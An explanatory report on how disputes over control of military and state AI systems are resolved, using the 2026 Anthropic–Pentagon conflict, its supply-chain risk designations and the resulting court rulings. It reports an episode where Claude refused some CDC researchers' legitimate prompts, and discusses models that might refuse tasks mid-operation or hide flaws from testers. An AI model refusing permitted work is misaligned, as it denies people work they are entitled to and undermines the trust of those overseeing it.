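# Institutional channels for resolving disputes over control of military and state AI systems

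## What it means to dispute control of a government AI system

Governments buy much of their artificial intelligence from private companies, often run it on servers owned by other companies, and feed it records held by several agencies. Control of such a system is the power to decide who may use it, for what purposes and with what data, and who may change it or switch it off. A dispute over control begins when two parties claim the right to make the same decision. The best-documented example is from early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) excluded the AI company Anthropic from its contracts. Anthropic had refused to authorise the use of its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order* (2026), issued by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,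 recounts these events.

The policy analyst Daniel Castro asked whether the executive, private vendors or Congress should set the limits on military AI. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), a think-tank summary of his argument, says that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle such matters. But setting these limits involves several decisions, and different parties can make different ones.

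### Five powers

Imagine a model that helps an army choose targets. It reads drone video and intercepted phone traffic and gives officers a ranked list of vehicles and buildings to examine. Five parties could share control of it like this:

| Power | What its holder decides | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which people and units may use the model | The army command that issues accounts |
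| Permitted use | Which tasks they may give it | The defence minister, through standing rules |
| Data | Which records it may read | The signals agency that owns the intercepts |
| Modification | Who may retrain or update it | The company that built it |
| Shut-off | Who may stop it running | The cloud provider that hosts it |

None of the five can run the system alone, but any one of them can disrupt it. If the signals agency withdraws its intercepts, the model still produces a ranked list, but from video only, and the officer reading it may not notice. The powers also overlap. A developer that retrains the model to refuse a task has narrowed the system's permitted use without changing the minister's rules, and an army command that closes every account has in effect switched the system off.

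In the United States, the powers that an agency and its AI supplier each start with depend largely on how the agency buys the model. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). If the agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the starting point is the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, which states what customers may not do with the model. If the agency adds an AI feature to its office software, the terms of the existing licence generally apply. Under an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the normal procurement rules, almost everything is negotiable. The Pentagon used other transactions in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

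A company may have a contractual right to limit how a government uses its AI system but no technical means of enforcing that limit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon's version of Claude was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. OpenAI describes a nearly opposite arrangement with the Pentagon. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but the company says that it runs the model only in the cloud and keeps full discretion over the classifiers, the filtering software that monitors use and can block it. Washington Technology points out that if a classifier blocks a lawful request, which side prevails depends on unpublished contract language.

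Parties sometimes disagree about who holds a power. Anthropic gave the district court in San Francisco sworn evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that the Pentagon did not rebut it. The appeals court nevertheless found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's law firm analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the table's terms, the San Francisco court looked for a power over the installed copy, while the appeals court also counted the power to shape the model before delivery and to offer a new version later.

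### Who is on each side

Disputes between a supplier and a state have the clearest procedure because the two usually have a contract. The supplier, however, can generally enforce only its own rights. If an agency unlawfully used OpenAI's model to search Americans' private data, then according to Washington Technology, OpenAI generally could not sue to enforce those people's Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, though it could treat the search as a breach of its agreement.

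Two bodies of the same state seldom take each other to court. When a tax authority refuses to open its files to a police AI model, a minister or president with authority over both usually settles the dispute. This can be quick, but it offers no protection if that superior is the person who wants the files.

The executive and the legislature dispute who writes the rules. An essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argues that Congress has imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which AI applications the US military may pursue, and that a supplier's refusal cannot fill the gap because the government will buy from someone else. It concludes that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. This seems right insofar as a contract binds only its signatories. But a statute needs someone who can discover a breach and bring it to a forum, and many of the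 difficulties described below arise at these steps.

A citizen who challenges the state tends to have the most at stake and the least information. For example, a person on a watch list may never learn that a model put them there. Governments can also have disputes with one another, such as when one state's army depends on a cloud service that another state regulates. No court has automatic authority over both states, and the International Court of Justice hears a case only when the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, so diplomats handle most of these disputes.

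The categories overlap. Anthropic's case was formally a supplier's case, but it also involved limits on mass surveillance, and most of the people with an interest in those limits were not in the courtroom.

### Where a dispute can go

A channel is any recognised procedure for deciding a dispute, and a venue is the body that hears it. Courts, the most familiar venue, apply existing law and issue orders that bind the parties.

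In the United States, losing bidders for government contracts can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which issues recommendations, or to the Court of Federal Claims, which can issue orders. Disputes during a contract follow a separate procedure under the Contract Disputes Act. This procedure is poorly suited to disputes over control because the contractor typically has to keep working and claim afterwards, usually for money. Tillipman (2026) adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the act does not cover other transactions. A company with that kind of agreement has only the dispute procedure it negotiated.

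Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government agencies. They can demand documents and question staff, and they finish with findings and recommendations rather than orders.

Internal review boards act before a system reaches its users. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments should use purchasing as a further check, because a legal review assesses whether a capability is lawful to use, while a purchaser can influence how the supplier designs it. This check requires staff, and a commentary on the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, warns of a widening gap between officials' authority to waive requirements and their capacity to oversee the result, as retirements, buyouts and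 job cuts shrink the acquisition workforce.

Legislatures can summon witnesses, withhold money and change the law, but they are better at setting general rules than at deciding individual disputes. Negotiation is usually the quickest channel and the least visible. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their agreement in a few days and announced amendments by 2 March 2026, after a public backlash. Tillipman notes that no formal legal or governance review prompted the amendments, and that the public learnt of them from a social media post by OpenAI's chief executive.

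### Six tests of a working venue

A venue can settle a dispute over control of a government AI system only if it has jurisdiction, access to secret facts, and the power to issue a binding decision quickly enough. The claimant must also have standing, and the loser must accept the result.

Jurisdiction, the legal authority to hear a particular kind of case, can split one dispute between two courts. The Pentagon issued two supply-chain risk designations against Anthropic, official findings that let an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. One rested on Section 3252, a defence procurement law, and Anthropic challenged it in San Francisco. The other rested on Section 4713, a broader procurement law that gives the excluded party 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) reports in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.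 Although Congress had named it as the venue, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to argue whether it had jurisdiction over the petition.

Jurisdiction also narrows the question a court can decide. The San Francisco court treated whether a company or the Pentagon should decide what AI is safe to do as a matter of public policy, and would not answer it. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The judge decided only whether the government broke the law when it went further, so neither side could have won a general ruling on who sets the limits.

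Standing is the legal right to bring a particular case. In US federal courts, a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A supplier whose contracts were cancelled can do this fairly easily, but a citizen who suspects surveillance will find it much harder. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights workers because they could not show that interception of their communications was certainly impending. Individual legislators also have difficulty, because courts usually treat a loss of legislative power as an injury to the institution and not to its members.

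The Anthropic litigation was fast by ordinary standards. The company sued on 9 March 2026, won a temporary order in San Francisco on 26 March and won most of its claims there on 27 August. In Washington it lost on 25 September and on 13 October asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government was still opposing that request on 18 November. But an officer can act on a ranked target list within minutes, so in a dispute about a single use of a model, even an unusually quick court will mostly rule after the use has happened.

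A body with the power to bind can issue orders that the parties must obey, but an order must also cover the measure that causes the harm. After the March injunction, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it did not cover the Section 4713 designation, which would have left Anthropic in much the same practical position as before. Others could read the injunction more broadly.

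The losing party's next actions show whether it accepts the channel. A party that appeals is still using the channel, as Anthropic did with its rehearing petition. Acceptance fails when officials ignore a ruling, or when they obey its wording but bring back the forbidden measure under another name. The second failure is hard to prove because a government may have a sound legal reason to try a different statute.

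### Interim relief and deference

Interim relief is a temporary order, such as a stay or a preliminary injunction, that holds while a case is decided. It is the main way courts compensate for how slowly they decide cases. US federal judges ask whether the claimant is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, how the harm to each side compares, and what the public interest requires. When the government is the opposing party, judges treat the last two questions as one.

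These questions leave judges a lot of discretion. The San Francisco court granted Anthropic an injunction against the measures before it. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the other designation, without ruling on the merits. It accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but was more concerned about having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. Such a refusal can matter more than the final judgment, because the agency may have replaced the system and the supplier may have lost other customers by the time the judgment comes.

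That weighing already includes some deference, a court's practice of accepting the executive's judgement on certain matters, especially national security. Defenders of deference can argue that officials have intelligence that judges lack and are accountable for military failures. In this case, the Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked only whether the exclusion was reasonable and read unclear passages of the statute in the government's favour.

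The objection to deference is that the security reason is often what the parties dispute, so a court that accepts it without checking lets one party decide the case. The San Francisco court agreed that it owed the government deference, but still compared the stated reason with the record. It found that a four-page memorandum contained the whole rationale, that two of the three challenged measures predated the memorandum, and that the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with the alleged saboteur. How much deference disadvantages a claimant therefore depends on how much of the record the judge can see and is willing to test.

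### What secrecy does to each venue

In a US court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the judge accepts the claim, the court excludes the evidence and sometimes dismisses the case. A procurement tribunal can admit lawyers with security clearances, but they may be unable to tell their client what they read. An inspector general usually sees more, but US law allows the Secretary of Defense to stop certain inquiries by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, and the public may get only a censored report. Members of an internal board may see the most, but they work for the organisation they are checking. Legislators can receive secret briefings that they are not free to discuss in open debate, which removes much of the pressure they can apply.

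Negotiation also suffers when a supplier cannot see how its customer uses a model, because the supplier cannot know whether the customer has kept the agreement. The San Francisco court found that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a limited monitoring function that records risk scores for prompts, but that Anthropic has no access to the scores.

### Public and factional use

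A dispute over control may be a sincere disagreement about public policy or one group's bid for power. A faction is a group, inside the state or competing to control it, that seeks an advantage over its rivals rather than a public purpose. Showing that someone used AI for a faction requires evidence of who ordered the use, against whom, under what legal authority, and who gained.

Suppose an army commander uses the targeting model to follow an opposition leader's convoy three days before an election. The leader's party calls it persecution, and the commander says there was a credible assassination threat. An order through the normal chain of command, copied to the leader's security team, would support the commander's account, while a verbal order from the president's campaign manager would support the party's. It would also matter whether the army gave the ruling party's candidate the same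 protection, whether any law let the military track a civilian, and whether police or campaign staff received the information about the convoy's movements.

No single answer is enough. Officials gain politically from almost any success, so political gain alone is weak evidence. A lack of legal authority may reflect haste or incompetence, and a faction that controls the legislature can pass a law authorizing its own actions. The choice of targets is probably the strongest evidence, particularly if the system singled out rivals and left alone comparable people on the ruling side. There must also be evidence that the AI did some of the work, such as query logs, written orders or testimony from operators. Evidence that a faction had access to a model, or talked about using one, shows only opportunity or intent.

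The motive for excluding a supplier is separate from the motive for using its model. The San Francisco court held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court's majority, ruling on the Section 4713 exclusion, concluded that officials had excluded the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Neither finding is evidence that anyone used Claude against a political rival.

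## Anthropic and the Pentagon: negotiation, ultimatum and blacklisting

The US military relied on Claude for more than a year before anyone in government called Anthropic a risk. The Pentagon began using the model in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit's account of the facts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it used Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partner companies.

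Officials seemed to grow more confident in the company over that year. A Pentagon security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified data. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans applied throughout this period, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk during that time.

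### Contractual and technical limits

The two bans belonged to one of three layers of protection that Anthropic applies to its models. The layers differ between the ordinary commercial product and the government version:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains this version, and makes it less likely to refuse classified material |
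| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | A full list of prohibited uses | A shorter list, which still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

By January 2026 the government's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had only the contract to rely on for the two remaining bans.

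At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit asked why Anthropic could not build the ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. One difficulty is that a model has only the information its user gives it. A request to identify the vehicle in a photograph usually doesn't indicate whether an analyst or a weapon will act on the answer.

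Training can still produce refusals that nobody wanted. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, although the San Francisco court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

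The Pentagon protects itself against a badly trained model mainly by testing each one before use. A deployed Claude model does not change, so updating it means training a replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement, and the Pentagon then decides whether to install it. In the San Francisco case, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could tamper with a model during an operation and argued instead that a future version might contain a flaw too well hidden for testers to find. Testing does have this limitation, but the court pointed out that many other technology suppliers could also slip unwanted functions into their updates.

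### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment in September 2025, according to the company's main filing in Washington, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to commercial AI. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

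This "all lawful uses" clause replaces a supplier's list of forbidden tasks with a requirement that uses be lawful. The Pentagon would still have to obey the Constitution, statutes and the laws of war. But the supplier could no longer treat a lawful use as a breach of contract, and the Pentagon's lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether a use was lawful. The clause gives the government full control over permitted use, one of the five powers described earlier.

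Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, and they exchanged drafts of contract language. On 15 January, Amodei detailed the company's proposed limits. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

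By then the Pentagon had less room to compromise. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy memorandum that required the clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Michael could no longer grant Anthropic an exception without going against a written instruction from his superior.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity in their emails, but the emails stayed courteous. Their tone later mattered in San Francisco, where the judge had to decide whether Anthropic's contract position or the publicity had provoked the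 government.

### Whether a supplier should hold a veto

The government's argument begins with who is accountable for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of defence, but neither can hold a software company to account for a lost battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company continuing to supply critical AI while reserving control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain during operations.

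A warship's crew might use an AI model to assign interceptors to a swarm of incoming drones. If the crew lets the model fire without approving each shot, one lawyer might call that lethal autonomous warfare, and another might say that shooting down machines is not lethal. The captain needs to know which interpretation applies before the attack. If several suppliers write their own restrictions, the captain also needs to know which supplier's model each system uses.

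In a sworn account, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's bans. That would have given Anthropic something close to a veto. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations, and the San Francisco court found no evidence of any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Both sides could be describing the same offer, since a company may see taking calls about exceptions as flexibility, while an officer under fire would reasonably see having to call as asking for permission.

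The Pentagon also argued that giving Anthropic access to its technical and operational infrastructure would bring "unacceptable risk" into its supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Katsas raised a broader concern at the May hearing. He called Anthropic a good corporate citizen but took its restrictions on election denial and misinformation as a sign that the company was deciding much more than which weapons its model could safely guide.

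Anthropic's main argument on weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that an error could kill American service members or civilians. As the developer, Anthropic had seen the model fail in training and testing, so it had information that a customer would lack. Anthropic was not refusing military work in general. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

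Anthropic's argument about surveillance was only partly about reliability. The company said that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, but also that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person and use a model to combine them into a detailed profile. If Anthropic was right about the law, a promise to follow it would give Americans little protection against such a use.

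The government's objection about accountability is most persuasive here, because Anthropic was asking for a limit that Congress had not enacted. Anthropic replied that it could decline to sell and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Whether such a refusal amounts to a veto depends on how easily the customer can replace the product. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. But Anthropic also quotes Pentagon officials calling Claude "far and away the best" model, and the military had already built it into working systems.

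Anthropic and the Pentagon may have differed little in practice over weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans made the final decisions in that conflict. But the Pentagon wanted the right to decide for itself whether humans would continue to make them.

### Why the ordinary channels did not settle it

The simplest solution was to end the relationship, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic lists the options that procurement law already provided. An agency can end a contract for its own convenience without alleging a breach, order a contractor to stop work, or negotiate the removal of a subcontractor. It can decline to give new contracts to a company it considers irresponsible. In serious cases it can bar the company from federal contracts, but it must first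 give notice and a chance to respond.

The government answered that these powers would not adequately cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, whose model might be built into another company's product. The worry is plausible given how Claude reached the military. But the San Francisco court noted that the Pentagon had not raised it in its internal justification, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies.

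Ending the relationship would also have left the underlying question unresolved. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* compares the dispute with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Maven, and the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Google's departure changed the suppliers but set no rule about what the system could do.

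A contract-dispute board could not have helped much either. In defence cases this is usually the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which decides claims under an existing contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what their next contract should say, and neither needed a board to interpret the current one. Michael himself wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted a military use that someone at Anthropic had questioned. In addition, the boards hear claims from companies that contract directly with the government, but the usage policy for Claude Gov applied through partner companies. A subcontractor normally has to persuade the main contractor to bring its claim.

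A 2025 ruling made bid protests less useful to companies that supply AI to other contractors. In *Percipient.ai v. United States*, a company with commercial image-recognition software challenged how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was obtaining similar technology through a larger contract held by CACI. Percipient, which had not bid for that contract, argued that the agency had broken a law requiring it to prefer suitable commercial products. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in government contract cases, ruled en banc (with all its active judges) that only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the government's contract has standing to protest, even when the complaint is that the agency broke a procurement law.

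When the military uses Claude through a partner's product, Anthropic is in much the same position as Percipient. If Anthropic bid for a contract itself, it would have standing to challenge an "all lawful uses" clause in the invitation to bid. It would probably struggle to win, since judges give agencies wide latitude to define what they need to buy.

The July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", which the Contract Disputes Act does not cover. Congress created these agreements partly to attract companies put off by normal procurement rules, but freedom from those rules also makes protests harder. The Government Accountability Office generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use this kind of agreement, and judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about when they can hear such cases. Anthropic's negotiations over the clause had no procedure for breaking a deadlock,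 so the Pentagon, as the more powerful party, set a deadline.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February 2026. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure.

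Hegseth ended with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the company from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed that act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Under its first title, the president can require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and perform them ahead of other work. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Presidents have delegated these powers to agencies, and the Pentagon routinely places priority orders for ordinary military supplies. Other parts of the act let the government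 subsidise production and gather information from industry.

The act clearly allows the Pentagon to get priority for something a company already sells, but it is much less clear that the Pentagon can use it to change the terms of sale. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may generally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have relied on the exception for established terms, since it says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The government could have replied that the exception covers matters such as price and payment, and that Congress wrote the power over services broadly. An order to retrain Claude so that it never refused a military task would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic would have had to make a new product. The government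 chose the designation instead, so no court had to resolve these questions.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the act is meant for companies whose products are needed for national defence and a supply-chain risk designation is meant for those whose products endanger it. The San Francisco court treated the combination as evidence that officials did not truly fear sabotage.

The threats can be partly reconciled. A military that depends on an indispensable but unreliable supplier might reasonably consider either forcing it to deliver or removing it. This explains the threats if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would withdraw its model or insist on its restrictions at a bad moment, but not if it feared that the company would secretly corrupt its models, since compelling Anthropic to keep supplying software would give it more opportunities to do so.

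Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He said the Pentagon was free to choose contractors who shared its vision, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The posts of 27 February

President Donald Trump announced the government's response on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate during the transition.

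A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of the order.

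Agencies with no part in the dispute reacted within hours. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civilian workforce, blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. Over the following week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs also cut off access, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Anthropic also lost customers in housing finance and health, although the disagreement was about two military uses.

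### What rival suppliers accepted

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. It launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, added OpenAI's ChatGPT and announced in January that xAI's Grok would follow. Google and xAI did not publish their contracts, so outsiders could not compare every term. But Hegseth's January memorandum required the "all lawful uses" clause in all AI contracts, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had not raised the same objections.

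OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and disclosed more than its competitors did. According to the company, the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In early March, OpenAI announced amendments adding that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. These provisions address the same two subjects as Anthropic's bans, but they rely heavily on existing rules, while Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even if the law allowed them.

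If OpenAI's control of the filters works as the company describes, OpenAI is better able in practice to interrupt a military task than Anthropic was with Claude Gov. Technical risk alone is therefore a weaker explanation for the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had accepted the law as the standard, and so had less reason to use its filters to block a lawful order.

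In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. The government later cited the memo as a reason for distrust, but the San Francisco court saw no indication that officials knew of it when they made the designation.

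### The designations of early March

On 2 March, after the decision had been made public, Michael completed the four-page memorandum setting out the risk. He wrote that Anthropic had raised its risk level by insisting on terms stricter than the law and by seeking an approval role in operations. He also accused the company of using the talks for publicity and of questioning a military use of its technology during active operations. The last accusation concerned a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the morality of the operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of its technology.

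Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under Section 3252 and Section 4713. Both laws require officials to consider less intrusive measures. Section 4713 also normally requires them to give a company notice and 30 days to respond before a decision, but Hegseth relied on its exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic argued that the claim of urgency was hard to believe because the Pentagon had known about the restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for months.

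Seventeen former national security officials also criticised the order of events, in a filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that announcing a decision four days before completing the review is typical of a pretext. They also feared that AI developers would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The officials supported Anthropic, and several had held senior posts under Democratic presidents, but the dates they relied on are not in dispute.

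Negotiations continued after Hegseth had signed. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received the letters notifying it that the designations were already in force. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts.

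More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, ten days before the Pentagon first showed Anthropic Michael's memorandum.

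## Anthropic and the Pentagon: two courts, two answers

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in a different court under each. It contested the Section 3252 designation the way companies challenge most federal decisions, by suing in a federal trial court, in this case in San Francisco. There it could also challenge President Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company, and the actions of agencies that had stopped dealing with it. On the same day, Anthropic filed a separate petition under a provision that sends challenges to Section 4713 exclusions directly to the D.C. Circuit, which reviewed only that exclusion (Anthropic, 2026).

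Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on almost everything. In Washington, two of the three judges ruled for the Pentagon.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress wrote Section 3252 after a 2010 Senate report warned that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Congress added Section 4713 in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two sections' definitions share several words but differ on who can pose a risk and what that person must do.

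| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they do it to | A national security system | Information technology that an agency buys |
| Who may use the law | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |

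To use Section 3252 against a supplier that refuses two uses of its model, the Pentagon has to treat the supplier as an adversary that might subvert a system. That is difficult when the supplier has announced its refusal and put it in a draft contract. Section 4713 covers "any person", which includes every supplier, so the case depends on whether the refusal counts as manipulating the product.

That depends partly on how the supplier refuses. Training a model to decline a task changes what the software does, but a contract clause does not. Anthropic's two bans on Claude Gov were contract clauses, which on their own fit neither definition comfortably. Trained refusals could fit Section 4713 if "manipulate" covers changes a developer makes openly to its own product.

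### The injunction in March and the refusal in April

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, and restored the previous status quo. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still switch suppliers by lawful means. The government complied. According to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, it removed the risk labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

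On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion because it thought Anthropic's likely financial losses mattered less than keeping judges out of wartime AI procurement. But it sped up the case and heard argument on 19 May.

After the refusal, a company that worked for both the Pentagon and a civilian agency could use Claude on the civilian contract, but the remaining designation still barred it from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. A contractor with one engineering team and one set of software tools would find it expensive to keep the two kinds of work separate, and might drop Claude altogether.

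### Free speech

Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the San Francisco case on the written record, without a trial, according to Roger Parloff, who covered the 30 July hearing for Lawfare. She gave judgment on 27 August.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had kept quiet.

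The government argued that the dispute was only about a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin replied that negotiations with a government can raise matters of great public importance, and that the limits on military AI were one such matter. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin relied mainly on what officials had written to assess their motive. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

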